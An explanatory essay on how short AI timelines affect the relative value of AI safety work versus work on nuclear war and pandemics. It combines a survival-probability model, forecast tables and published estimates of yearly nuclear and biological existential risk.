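# How short AI timelines change the comparison between AI safety and work on nuclear war and pandemics

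## What is being compared, and where the timeline enters

Existential risks are events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Much of the research on them concerns advanced artificial intelligence, nuclear war and pandemics. Funders, governments and people choosing a career have to divide limited money and working years among these risks, and the right division depends partly on when AI will transform the world. If that happens in ten years rather than fifty, there is less time for a nuclear war to destroy humanity's prospects first, so work to prevent one seems to be worth less. But researchers also have less time to make the AI safe, so a comparison has to account for how the timeline affects both kinds of work.

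An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, gave two examples of such a loss in an interview with Andy Fitch: a collapse that leaves people as foragers forever in a ruined environment, and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, as a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. Under either definition, a war that kills hundreds of millions of people but leaves the survivors able to rebuild is not an existential catastrophe, so an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is less likely than a nuclear war.

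Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The AI transition is the period in which TAI is developed and takes effect, and a timeline, T, is the number of years from now until that transition. Much of the literature is instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across a wide range of tasks, or superintelligence, which far surpasses people.

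Alignment work is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It is part of AI safety work, which also includes rules for testing and releasing new systems. Non-AI risk is existential risk from anything other than AI takeover, including pandemics that people cause with AI's help. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus, for example, that counts as non-AI risk because a person is choosing the harm.

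Marginal value is the gain from one more unit of money or labour. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, calculates the marginal value of work on a problem as the chance that humanity will face the problem, multiplied by the chance that one more unit of work solves it. Spending another million dollars on a huge risk can therefore be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to reduce that risk.

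### State risk and step risk

As long as several countries keep nuclear arsenals, each year brings some chance of a catastrophic war. This is a state risk, which comes from being in a dangerous condition and grows with the time spent in it. Asteroids are the textbook example, since a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, which Ord calls a transition risk, comes from moving from one condition to another. It occurs once, during the transition, and a longer wait beforehand does not in itself increase it. AI is perhaps the clearest example. The distinction appears to come from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*.

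*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) illustrates the two kinds of risk with a patient who has severe heart disease. Without treatment, the patient will probably survive any given day, but the risk of death accumulates over the months. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but a patient who survives it can expect to live many more years. The paper asks what would be best for people who are already alive, so its advice on when to launch superintelligence does not answer a question about existential risk. The structure of the patient's choice still applies to the comparison here.

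Pandemics are harder to classify than nuclear war. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats natural pandemics as a state risk but synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, as a step risk, because it is a dangerous technology whose arrival humanity has to get through. That has some merit, but once many people can build a dangerous pathogen, each further year adds to the chance that one of them will, as with a state risk. It seems better to treat engineered pandemics as a state risk whose yearly chance changes as the technology spreads.

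A shorter timeline cuts state risk directly, because fewer years pass before the transition. It changes the step risk from AI only if it changes how the transition goes, for instance by leaving researchers less prepared.

### The two edges of a short timeline

The first edge concerns exposure to other dangers. With fewer years before the transition, non-AI dangers have less chance to strike first, so work against them has less to prevent. *Differential technological development*, an early post from the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, illustrates this with a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, of which 5 percentage points came from advanced AI. The post spreads the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100 and assumes that safe AI would make the remaining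 danger negligible. On these assumptions, AI arriving one year sooner reduces the other risks by about 0.16 points, and ten years sooner by 1.65. Open Philanthropy has little confidence in the survey's figures and warns that an even spread can mislead. If a dangerous technology is due in 2060 and AI in 2050, bringing AI forward does not change the risk from that technology, because AI would have arrived first anyway.

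Other people have applied the idea to the choice between projects. In a report written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early, because many people will have a chance to work on the later ones and some other disaster may come first. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, looked only about 20 years ahead when he compared work on resilient foods with AI safety, because if AI arrives early, there are fewer years under nuclear threat. Will Aldred later generalised the point in a forum note, claiming that TAI makes everything else less important. In his example, the chance of a nuclear conflict before TAI falls from 22 to 7 per cent when the timeline shrinks from 50 years to 15. He acknowledged that this assumes the world after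 TAI will be so different that today's dangers stop mattering in their present form.

Short timelines also limit what alignment researchers can get done. Cotton-Barratt points out that if the world needs a solution sooner, less work will have gone into it. Some projects will miss the deadline. For example, a research programme that needs eight years to produce its first useful result won't help with a transition that comes in six.

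A short deadline clearly limits what the whole field can do, but it doesn't necessarily reduce what the next researcher achieves. Cotton-Barratt expects diminishing returns, so a year of work should do more when added to a small total than to a large one. One of his two models of the problem favors work on early scenarios, while the other favors work on late ones. Someone deciding where to work needs to know how the deadline changes the value of one more person, which is still an open question.

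A person can also accept one of these effects without the other. Someone who expects nuclear weapons to stay just as dangerous after the transition can deny that a short timeline weakens the case for work on nuclear war, yet agree that it leaves less time for alignment research. Someone else may think that most useful alignment research will happen in the last few years before the transition, whenever that is. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a reason for this view: the closer the transition, the surer researchers can be that they are experimenting on the kind of system that will matter. On this view, a short timeline reduces useful alignment work fairly little, while the loss of exposure years still counts fully against work on nuclear war.

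### The ledger

Two probabilities are enough to set the comparison down. Let N, the cumulative non-AI risk, be the chance that a non-AI existential catastrophe happens before the AI transition. Let A, the AI transition risk, be the chance that the transition ends in existential catastrophe, given that humanity reaches it. Humanity has to get through both, so its chance of coming out safely on the far side is

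(1 − N)(1 − A).

Suppose someone could remove all non-AI risk before the transition. The chance of a safe outcome would rise to 1 − A, and the gain would be

(1 − A) − (1 − N)(1 − A) = N(1 − A).

Removing all the AI transition risk instead would raise the chance to 1 − N, a gain of

(1 − N) − (1 − N)(1 − A) = A(1 − N).

The factor 1 − A in the first gain makes preventing nuclear war worth less when AI is more dangerous, because a humanity saved from nuclear war still has to get through the AI transition. Even if the transition never came, with a constant yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years, and halving the risk would add only another 1,000. The very large value that people attach to preventing an existential catastrophe depends on humanity eventually reaching a far lower yearly risk, and safe AI is one way of getting there.

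The difference between the two gains is A − N. So if we could eliminate either risk entirely, but not both, eliminating the more probable one would bring the larger gain. The figures below are invented to show how each advantage affects the comparison.

| Case | N | A | Gain from removing non-AI risk | Gain from removing AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer timeline | 2% | 10% | 1.8 points | 9.8 points |
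| Half the exposure, AI risk unchanged | 1% | 10% | 0.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Half the exposure, less time to prepare | 1% | 15% | 0.85 points | 14.85 points |

Halving the exposure halves the gain on the non-AI side and barely changes the gain on the AI side. The lost preparation in the last row then makes the AI problem 50% larger, which raises the value of a complete solution. Whether anyone can find one in the time left requires a separate estimate.

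Others have used the same product of two survival chances to ask when advanced AI ought to arrive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the risk of launching a superintelligent system with the background risk of waiting. If the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, waiting is safer until the launch risk is down to about 1 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Open Philanthropy considers a case in which 20 more years of research would halve a 5 per cent AI risk. Each year of delay then lowers AI risk by 0.125 percentage points but adds 0.16 points of background risk, so earlier arrival is safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* combines a guess that a year of alignment research lowers AI risk by a full percentage point with Ord's much lower figures for nuclear war and natural pandemics, and finds that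 delay is safer when only those dangers are weighed against AI. Someone choosing between projects usually cannot change the arrival date and has to rely on a forecast of it, but will need the same quantities.

According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in his book that the state risks of the years before AI were low relative to the step risk from AI itself. The notes also include an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so some step between a bare star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extraordinarily hard. An AI that seized control and spread through space would be as visible as the species that built it, so AI takeover of that kind cannot be the hard step. If the hard step lies in humanity's future, it is probably some other danger, and quite possibly one that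 comes before AI. One reader replied that the known risks, even added together, do not look nearly deadly enough for this, which suggests that the hard step is already in the past. The argument gives no yearly rate and identifies no particular danger, so it is of little use for estimating N, though it is a reason not to rule out high values.

A is conditional on humanity reaching the transition, but published estimates are often unconditional. These include Cotton-Barratt's probability of facing a problem and Ord's figure of about 10 per cent for a catastrophe from unaligned AI this century. To convert Ord's figure into A, a reader has to divide it by the chance that humanity reaches the transition this century. If that chance is 80 per cent, A is 12.5 per cent, or somewhat more if the transition can also end badly in other ways.

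The inputs are easiest to estimate in this order:

1. The timeline T, as a probability distribution over arrival dates, since a single year hides the chance of a much longer exposure.
2. The yearly hazard, h: the chance per year of a non-AI existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Together with T it gives N.
3. How much carries across the transition. The ledger counts only non-AI catastrophes that come before it, which is right only if those risks stop mattering afterwards. This is the cut-off assumption.
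4. The AI transition risk A, how far alignment work can lower it before the deadline, and the lead time L, the years between starting a project and its first reduction of risk.
5. The effectiveness multiple, m. No real project removes a whole risk, so the two gains have to be scaled to what one more unit of effort can do. If that unit would remove a thousandth of AI risk or five thousandths of non-AI risk, m is 5.

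With these, we can solve for the break-even timeline, the value of T at which non-AI work and AI safety work are worth the same.

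## Turning a timeline forecast into years of exposure

Humanity gets through a single year without a non-AI existential catastrophe with probability 1 − h, where h is the yearly hazard. Because h is the chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, the chances for successive years simply multiply. If h stays the same throughout, humanity gets through T years with probability (1 − h)^T, so the cumulative non-AI risk is

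N = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

For small risks, N is approximately hT, the yearly hazard times the number of years. At a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year over 50 years, the full formula gives 0.499 per cent and the shortcut gives 0.5 per cent. The shortcut slightly overestimates N because it counts the chance of a catastrophe in year 30 even in cases where the world already ended in year 3. If the hazard changes over time, as it may for engineered pandemics, the shortcut becomes the sum of the yearly hazards.

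Aldred's forum example assumes a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of nuclear conflict. With this formula, the risk is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22 per cent, for the 50-year timeline and 1 − 0.995^15, or 7 per cent, for the 15-year one. The shortcut gives 25 and 7.5 per cent, which is close enough for the shorter timeline but a bit rough for the longer one.

Both results are chances of a nuclear conflict, not of an existential catastrophe. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that one conflict in a hundred caused an existential catastrophe. The yearly risk would then be 0.005 per cent, and the cumulative risk would be about 0.25 per cent over 50 years and 0.075 per cent over 15. The shorter timeline would still cut the risk by about 70 per cent, but the absolute reduction would be only about 0.175 percentage points.

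Aldred assumed that the risk in one year is independent of the risk in any other. That can't be quite right, since nobody knows whether the yearly risk is fairly low or fairly high, and whichever it is will probably persist for many years. But the assumption makes little difference here. If the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 per cent, the average is still 0.5 per cent. The chance of a conflict is then 20.6 per cent over 50 years instead of 22.2, and 7.1 per cent over 15 years instead of 7.2.

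He also took T to be the date TAI would arrive without a nuclear conflict. A war that humanity survived could set AI research back by decades and leave the survivors exposed for longer than the original timeline.

### Why the median is the wrong number

People usually give a timeline as one date, most often the median, the date by which they think TAI is as likely as not to have arrived. The date is uncertain, so T has to be a range of possible dates with a probability for each. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a note on when to spend resources on making AI go well, recommends weighing each timeline scenario by its probability and by how much a strategy would achieve in that scenario. For non-AI risk, that means working out N for each possible date and averaging the results, weighted by probability. When h is small, each N is close to hT, so the average is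 close to h times the mean of T, not the median.

Someone might give a 55 per cent chance that TAI comes in 5 years, 25 per cent that it comes in 15 and 20 per cent that it comes in 60.

| Years until TAI | Probability | Contribution to the mean | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 2.75 years | 15% |
| 15 | 25% | 3.75 years | 20% |
| 60 | 20% | 12 years | 65% |
| All scenarios | 100% | 18.5 years | 100% |

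The median is 5 years but the mean is 18.5, so using the median understates the exposure by a factor of 3.7. About 65 per cent of the exposure comes from a scenario this person thinks is unlikely. They could believe that TAI will probably be here in five years and still have good reason to expect nearly four times as much nuclear risk as a five-year timeline implies.

Using the mean is itself an approximation. With a hazard of 0.5 per cent, it gives a cumulative risk of 9.25 per cent in this example, while averaging the exact values gives 8.4 per cent. It fails if TAI might never come, because the mean is then infinite. The full formula still works, because a 4 per cent chance that TAI never arrives can add at most 4 percentage points to N, however long humanity waits.

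Real forecasts have long late tails too. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) collects predictions on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public. In August 2025 the median prediction was 19 April 2027, about 20 months away, but a quarter of the probability lay after June 2030, and 2.3 per cent lay after the year 2200. That 2.3 per cent alone adds four years to the mean time until the milestone. Even with all the probability in each range placed at the range's earliest date, the mean would be about 5.6 years, more than three times the median. Few forecasters can have thought hard about the year 2200, so the 2.3 per cent deserves little trust, but it affects the mean more than all the probability before 2030 does.

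A headline date may be the mode, the single most likely year, which usually comes before the median in a forecast with a long late tail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how superhuman AI might arrive. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Anyone who took T from the title would have used the lowest of the three possible summaries (mode, median and mean).

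The tail can also grow over time. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind that scenario, told a reader that if timelines start to look longer, its forecasters might become less confident, because their uncertainty would spread over more years in the right tail. A year of disappointing AI progress could therefore push the mean later by more than the median.

### The years a project can cover

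A new project protects nobody until it starts to work. If its lead time is L, it covers only T − L years, and none at all if TAI arrives first. The risk it can act on is the chance that humanity gets through the first L years and then meets a catastrophe before TAI:

(1 − h)^L − (1 − h)^T, or roughly h(T − L).

An agreement between nuclear powers that takes three years to negotiate has 2 covered years, in which it can prevent a war, under a 5-year timeline and 17 under a 20-year timeline. The longer timeline is 4 times as long but gives the agreement 8.5 times as many covered years. Short timelines therefore hurt new projects more than the fall in total exposure suggests. A programme that is already running has no lead time left, so its covered years fall only in proportion to the length of the timeline.

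Lead time also makes the late scenarios more important. For the forecaster in the table, the agreement would cover 2, 12 or 57 years, which averages 15.5, and the 60-year scenario supplies 74 per cent of that. If negotiations took six years instead of three, there would be a 55 per cent chance that TAI arrived before the agreement did anything. The average would fall to about 13 years, with the late scenario supplying 83 per cent. (Subtracting six from the mean of 18.5 gives 12.5, which is slightly too low, because a project that comes a year late covers zero years rather than minus one.)

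This changes if the project's effects wear off. Suppose the agreement takes three years to negotiate and lapses ten years after it comes into force. It then covers 2 years in the earliest scenario and 10 in each of the others, for an average of 5.6 years, and the 60-year scenario contributes only 36 per cent of that average. So the chance of a very late transition matters a great deal for lasting changes, such as getting rid of weapons, and much less for measures that need regular renewal.

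### Forecasts in November 2026

Researchers have put a lot of effort into predicting when TAI will arrive but apparently much less into how the date affects existential risk, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* pointed out in 2022. Perhaps for that reason, hardly anyone states a forecast in a form that can be put directly into the formula.

The AI Futures Project has some of the shortest timelines, and they have changed quickly. For much of 2026 its main milestone was the automated coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

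By November the group had turned to a stronger milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

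Their biggest piece of evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the forecasters had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive model. Their methods now date the superhuman researcher to between February 2027 and mid-2028.

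The group published in a hurry and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it doubts they would change the main conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also worries that some people are overreacting. A forecast that moved this far in three months could easily move again, in either direction.

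Metaculus forecasts have already moved in both directions. In June 2026 the median date for weakly general AI was 23 June 2028, more than a year later than it had been the previous August. It has since moved earlier, to 3 September 2027, with a quarter of the probability after 1 November 2029. Metaculus's more demanding question, on the first general AI system, also requires robotic abilities and has a median of 8 November 2030.

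In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that, to count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform professionals in the top tenth of their fields at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. The experts' median forecast for its arrival was 2050.

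If the median forecast for AGI is 2050, there is an even chance that it comes later. Counting every arrival before 2050 as immediate and every later one as happening in 2050 underestimates the years of exposure, but still gives a mean of about 12.

There is some reason to think the panel expects AGI too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it less. That should move the 2050 median somewhat earlier, but 18 months of results are weak evidence about how likely AGI is to take until 2080.

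The largest survey is by AI Impacts, a project that has polled AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, from 1,580 researchers. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample.

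| Forecast | Event | Central estimate | Years from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | About 1 or less |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | About 1, at even odds |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | 0.8 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | November 2030 | 4 |
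| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | 16 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, in Lee | AI better than top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work | 2050 | 24 |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | Automation of every occupation | 2098 | 72 |

All the figures in the last column come from medians or other central estimates, not from the mean that the exposure formula requires.

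### Which date ends the exposure

Much of the spread in the table comes from differences in what people were asked to predict. AI Impacts got answers 56 years apart by asking about every task in one question and every occupation in another. It isn't sure why the gap is so large, but suggests that the different definitions and wording may be part of it. Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027", and Lee asks how anyone will be able to score that.

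In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would arrive, and 22.3 per cent replied that it already exists, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Presumably none of those researchers thinks nuclear war has already stopped threatening humanity's future, as they would have to if AGI in this sense ended the exposure.

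The date that matters for N is when AI has changed the world so much that a nuclear war or a pandemic can no longer end humanity's prospects as it could before. Whether such a date exists depends on the cut-off assumption. An automated coder doesn't bring about such a change, because countries would still have nuclear missiles and a terrorist with a laboratory could still release a virus. A superhuman AI researcher could lead to something much more powerful within months, but until it does, it will have changed only one industry.

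Thezvi lists several other events that people may mean when they talk about timelines. They include AI's first effects in the physical world, visible AI takeover, and a point of no return after which human decisions can't change the outcome. If the transition goes badly, exposure to other risks ends at the point of no return, because a nuclear war can't destroy prospects that are already gone. If it goes well, exposure continues until the new technology has made people safer, which could take years longer.

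So T is the forecast date plus a gap, and the gap is uncertain as well. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead adjusted his model of the gap between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For each simulated future, he picked a maximum length at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, and in a quarter of them he also set a minimum of six months. The modeled gap ends when that AI exists, before it has had time to change anything. A three-year gap makes T four times as long if the milestone is one year away, but hardly matters if the milestone is decades away.

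Mixing definitions can also make T too long. Anyone who uses the 2098 date assumes that nuclear war stays just as dangerous until AI has taken over every occupation, although AI could transform the world well before then.

### Late and delayed transitions

Several of the shortest forecasts leave out the chance that a deliberate slowdown delays TAI. Since August, the AI Futures Project has explicitly forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That makes sense for a forecast of the technology, but an estimate of exposure needs the date on which TAI will actually arrive, which depends on the chance of a slowdown. A 30 per cent chance of a ten-year delay adds three years to the mean, which is longer than some current median estimates of the time until TAI.

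The technology could also turn out to be harder to build than it looks. In August, Halstead's model gave a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent, partly to allow for unforeseen problems. He has since shortened his timelines, but the August figures are useful because they leave an explicit 20 per cent for dates after January 2035, though they don't indicate how much later.

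Suppose someone applies those probabilities to TAI itself, and places the first 60 per cent two years from now and the next 20 per cent five and a half years from now. The mean wait is 5.3 years if the last 20 per cent averages 15 years from now, and 12.3 years if it averages 50. Work against nuclear war and pandemics has more than twice as much risk to prevent in the second case, even though both forecasts have the same median and the same probabilities for 2030 and 2035. To estimate N properly, we would have to ask forecasters how much longer they would expect to wait if TAI hadn't arrived by 2035, which they seldom publish.

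## Estimating the yearly risk from nuclear war and pandemics

The exposure formula uses a yearly hazard, h, and a timeline. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can calculate h directly from the historical record. Forecasters have to estimate it from smaller events, and it is easy to mistake the probability of one of those events for h.

In January 2024, the Metaculus community gave a 29 per cent chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon in war before 2050, or about 1.3 per cent a year. Most such wars would leave nearly everyone on Earth alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced forecasts for much deadlier wars. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions and tried to change each other's minds. The median superforecaster gave a 1.83 per cent chance that nuclear war would kill more than a tenth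 of humanity by 2050, or 0.066 per cent a year. For human extinction from nuclear war, meaning fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the median was 0.01 per cent by 2050, or 0.00036 per cent a year.

Using the chance of a detonation as h would overstate that extinction risk by a factor of about 3,700. Since h also includes permanent collapse, it should be somewhat higher than the extinction figure. How much higher depends on how likely recovery is, which the tournament's extinction question doesn't cover.

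### Nuclear war

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over the next 100 years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly. He intended his figures to show the right order of magnitude and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. A forum review, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, questions whether anyone can be even that precise.

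In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord concluded that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote the book. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought the nuclear powers closer to war, and the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also withdrawn its support. Ord gave no new number because he had rounded the old ones coarsely and none had changed much. He said he hadn't put the risk higher originally because there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with present arsenals to extinction. Much of his 1 in 1,000 estimate is presumably an allowance for things nobody has modelled.

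Vasco Grilo, a contractor for an organisation that plans how to feed people after disasters, arrived at a very different figure in 2024. He put the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², about 1 in 170 billion. He started by multiplying three probabilities:

1. A 1.31 per cent yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, from the Metaculus forecast.
2. A 4.22 per cent chance that such a war leaves the world unable to produce enough food. Grilo ran a million simulations, varying the number of detonations, the share aimed at non-military targets and the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere, where it blocks sunlight. His two sources for the soot per kilotonne differ by a factor of 68, so he used a distribution wide enough to cover both. Food runs short in his model once there are 84 million tonnes of soot, assuming that people share food equally,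 waste none at home and eat the crops they now feed to animals.
3. A one-in-a-million chance that humanity dies out if food runs short, because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years.

The product is 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Grilo then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of this number and 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, a much lower estimate he had derived from the death tolls of past wars. That gave him 5.93 × 10⁻¹².

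Ord's yearly figure is about 1.7 million times Grilo's, but they don't necessarily disagree about how likely a terrible nuclear war is. Grilo's first two steps give a 0.055 per cent yearly chance of a war that causes a global food shortage. That is close to the superforecasters' 0.066 per cent for a war that kills a tenth of humanity, though the two events aren't quite the same. Ord's 0.001 per cent would follow if about 1 in 55 of the wars in Grilo's estimate ended in an existential catastrophe, whereas Grilo assumes that one in a million ends in extinction. This difference accounts for a factor of 18,000, partly because Ord's definition covers more than extinction. Taking the geometric mean accounts for the remaining factor of 93.

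The one-in-a-million step is the weakest part of Grilo's calculation. As one reader pointed out, a million years is how long mammal species last across good times and bad, but the calculation needs the chance of dying out in a global famine. If both chances are one in a million, famine adds no danger and nuclear war poses no extinction risk. Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than a typical mammal species, and would be in its position only when food ran short. That is possible, but the analogy is loose, and four orders of magnitude depend on it. Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 paper on nuclear winter, guessed that the chance of extinction after a worse winter, with 150 million tonnes of soot, is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Using the top of Oman's range in the third step, without a geometric mean, gives a yearly risk of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is still about 180 times lower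 than Ord's figure.

The geometric mean is also a questionable choice if the estimate is meant to guide spending. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, and a 90 per cent chance that it is practically zero, should act as if the risk were 1 in a million, however close to zero the low figure is. An ordinary average of Grilo's two numbers would have halved the higher one, whereas the geometric mean divided it by 93.

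Grilo's defence is that a model deserves less weight if it predicts something far outside the record of past wars. But that record is not enough to determine such small probabilities. When he fitted a curve to war deaths between 1400 and 2000, he got a yearly chance of extinction below one in a billion only if he used the 33 deadliest years or fewer. Someone who gives 99 per cent weight to Grilo's estimate and 1 per cent to Ord's should still put h for nuclear war at about 1 in 10 million, 17,000 times Grilo's estimate.

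Carl Shulman, who has long argued that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone, agrees with Grilo that Ord's figure is too high as an estimate of extinction. But he thinks the calculation misses most of the existential risk, which is indirect. An all-out war could release hidden stocks of biological weapons. It could also wreck the economies of Russia and the NATO countries, leave China dominant just as very powerful AI arrives, and so make a permanent dictatorship more likely. Grilo would not be surprised if the chance of such an outcome this century were below 1 in 100 million. In the ledger, the release of weapons belongs in N, but the harm from a war changing who builds advanced AI belongs in A, so an estimate of h won't capture it.

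The tournament's forecasts are the best available check on whether people expect the risk to be spread evenly over time. They date from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The organisers worried about spreading dangerous information, so they asked about pathogens in a separate survey, with 2100 as the only end date.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
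| Nuclear war kills over 10% of humanity | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 10% of humanity | Superforecasters | | | 0.8% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 10% of humanity | Biological risk experts | | | 3% |
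| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | | | 0.01% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | Biological risk experts | | | 1% |

The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk from nuclear war average 1.25 in a million a year up to 2030 and 9.5 in a million a year up to 2100, more than seven times as much. The nuclear experts' average is nearly three times as high over the longer period. Both groups evidently expected the later decades to be more dangerous. The superforecasters predicted only 6 per cent more warheads in 2040 than in 2022, so they must have expected wars to become more frequent or more likely to escalate, or people to become less able to survive them. Dividing a forecast for the whole century by the number of years therefore exaggerates the yearly risk for someone with a five-year AI timeline.

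### Pandemics

Ord put the risk over 100 years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. The 1 in 30 is about 0.034 per cent a year, 33 times his figure for nuclear war. Engineered pandemics make up about 97 per cent of his total for nuclear war and pandemics.

In the 2024 talk, Ord saw both good and bad signs on pandemics and again gave no new estimate. Covid had exposed weak institutions, and governments spent disappointingly little afterwards on preparing for the next pandemic. Researchers were still making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. But companies had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two. Ord was also hopeful about machines that read all the genetic material in a sample, which could detect an unknown disease early, and about filters and ultraviolet light that clean indoor air.

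*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* shows that the tournament's superforecasters and biological risk experts disagreed most about extinction from an engineered pathogen, for which the experts' median estimate was 100 times as high. For a pathogen killing a tenth of humanity, it was only about four times as high. Dividing each group's first median by its second suggests that superforecasters expected roughly 1 in 80 of these disasters to end in extinction, and experts 1 in 3. As with nuclear war, the groups disagreed mostly about how likely a catastrophe is to cause extinction. The experts also weren't a neutral sample, since about 42 per cent of the tournament's experts across all subjects had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has promoted work on existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

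*Ajeya's Quick takes* (Cotra, 2025) gives a newer estimate of roughly 1 to 3 per cent for existential risk from biology. Ajeya Cotra relied largely on a colleague who works on biosecurity and posts as ASB. She believes the figure covers people who use AI to invent worse pathogens and release them, deliberately or by accident, but excludes an AI that uses a pathogen to take over. This matches the definition of non-AI risk used here. The figure also takes her colleague's short timelines into account, so it is closer to N than to a risk per century. If most of the danger falls in the next ten years, 1 to 3 per cent means 0.1 to 0.3 per cent a year, which is three to nine times what Ord's figure implies.

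The philosopher David Thorstad thinks there is very little evidence behind numbers like these. In *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, he argues that Ord doesn't give enough support for either of his pandemic estimates. Responding to Cotra, he added that he has struggled to get anyone to tell him exactly what they fear, and that the answers he does get aren't very plausible. ASB answered that he would consider mirror life an existential risk if the world were unprepared. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and plants.

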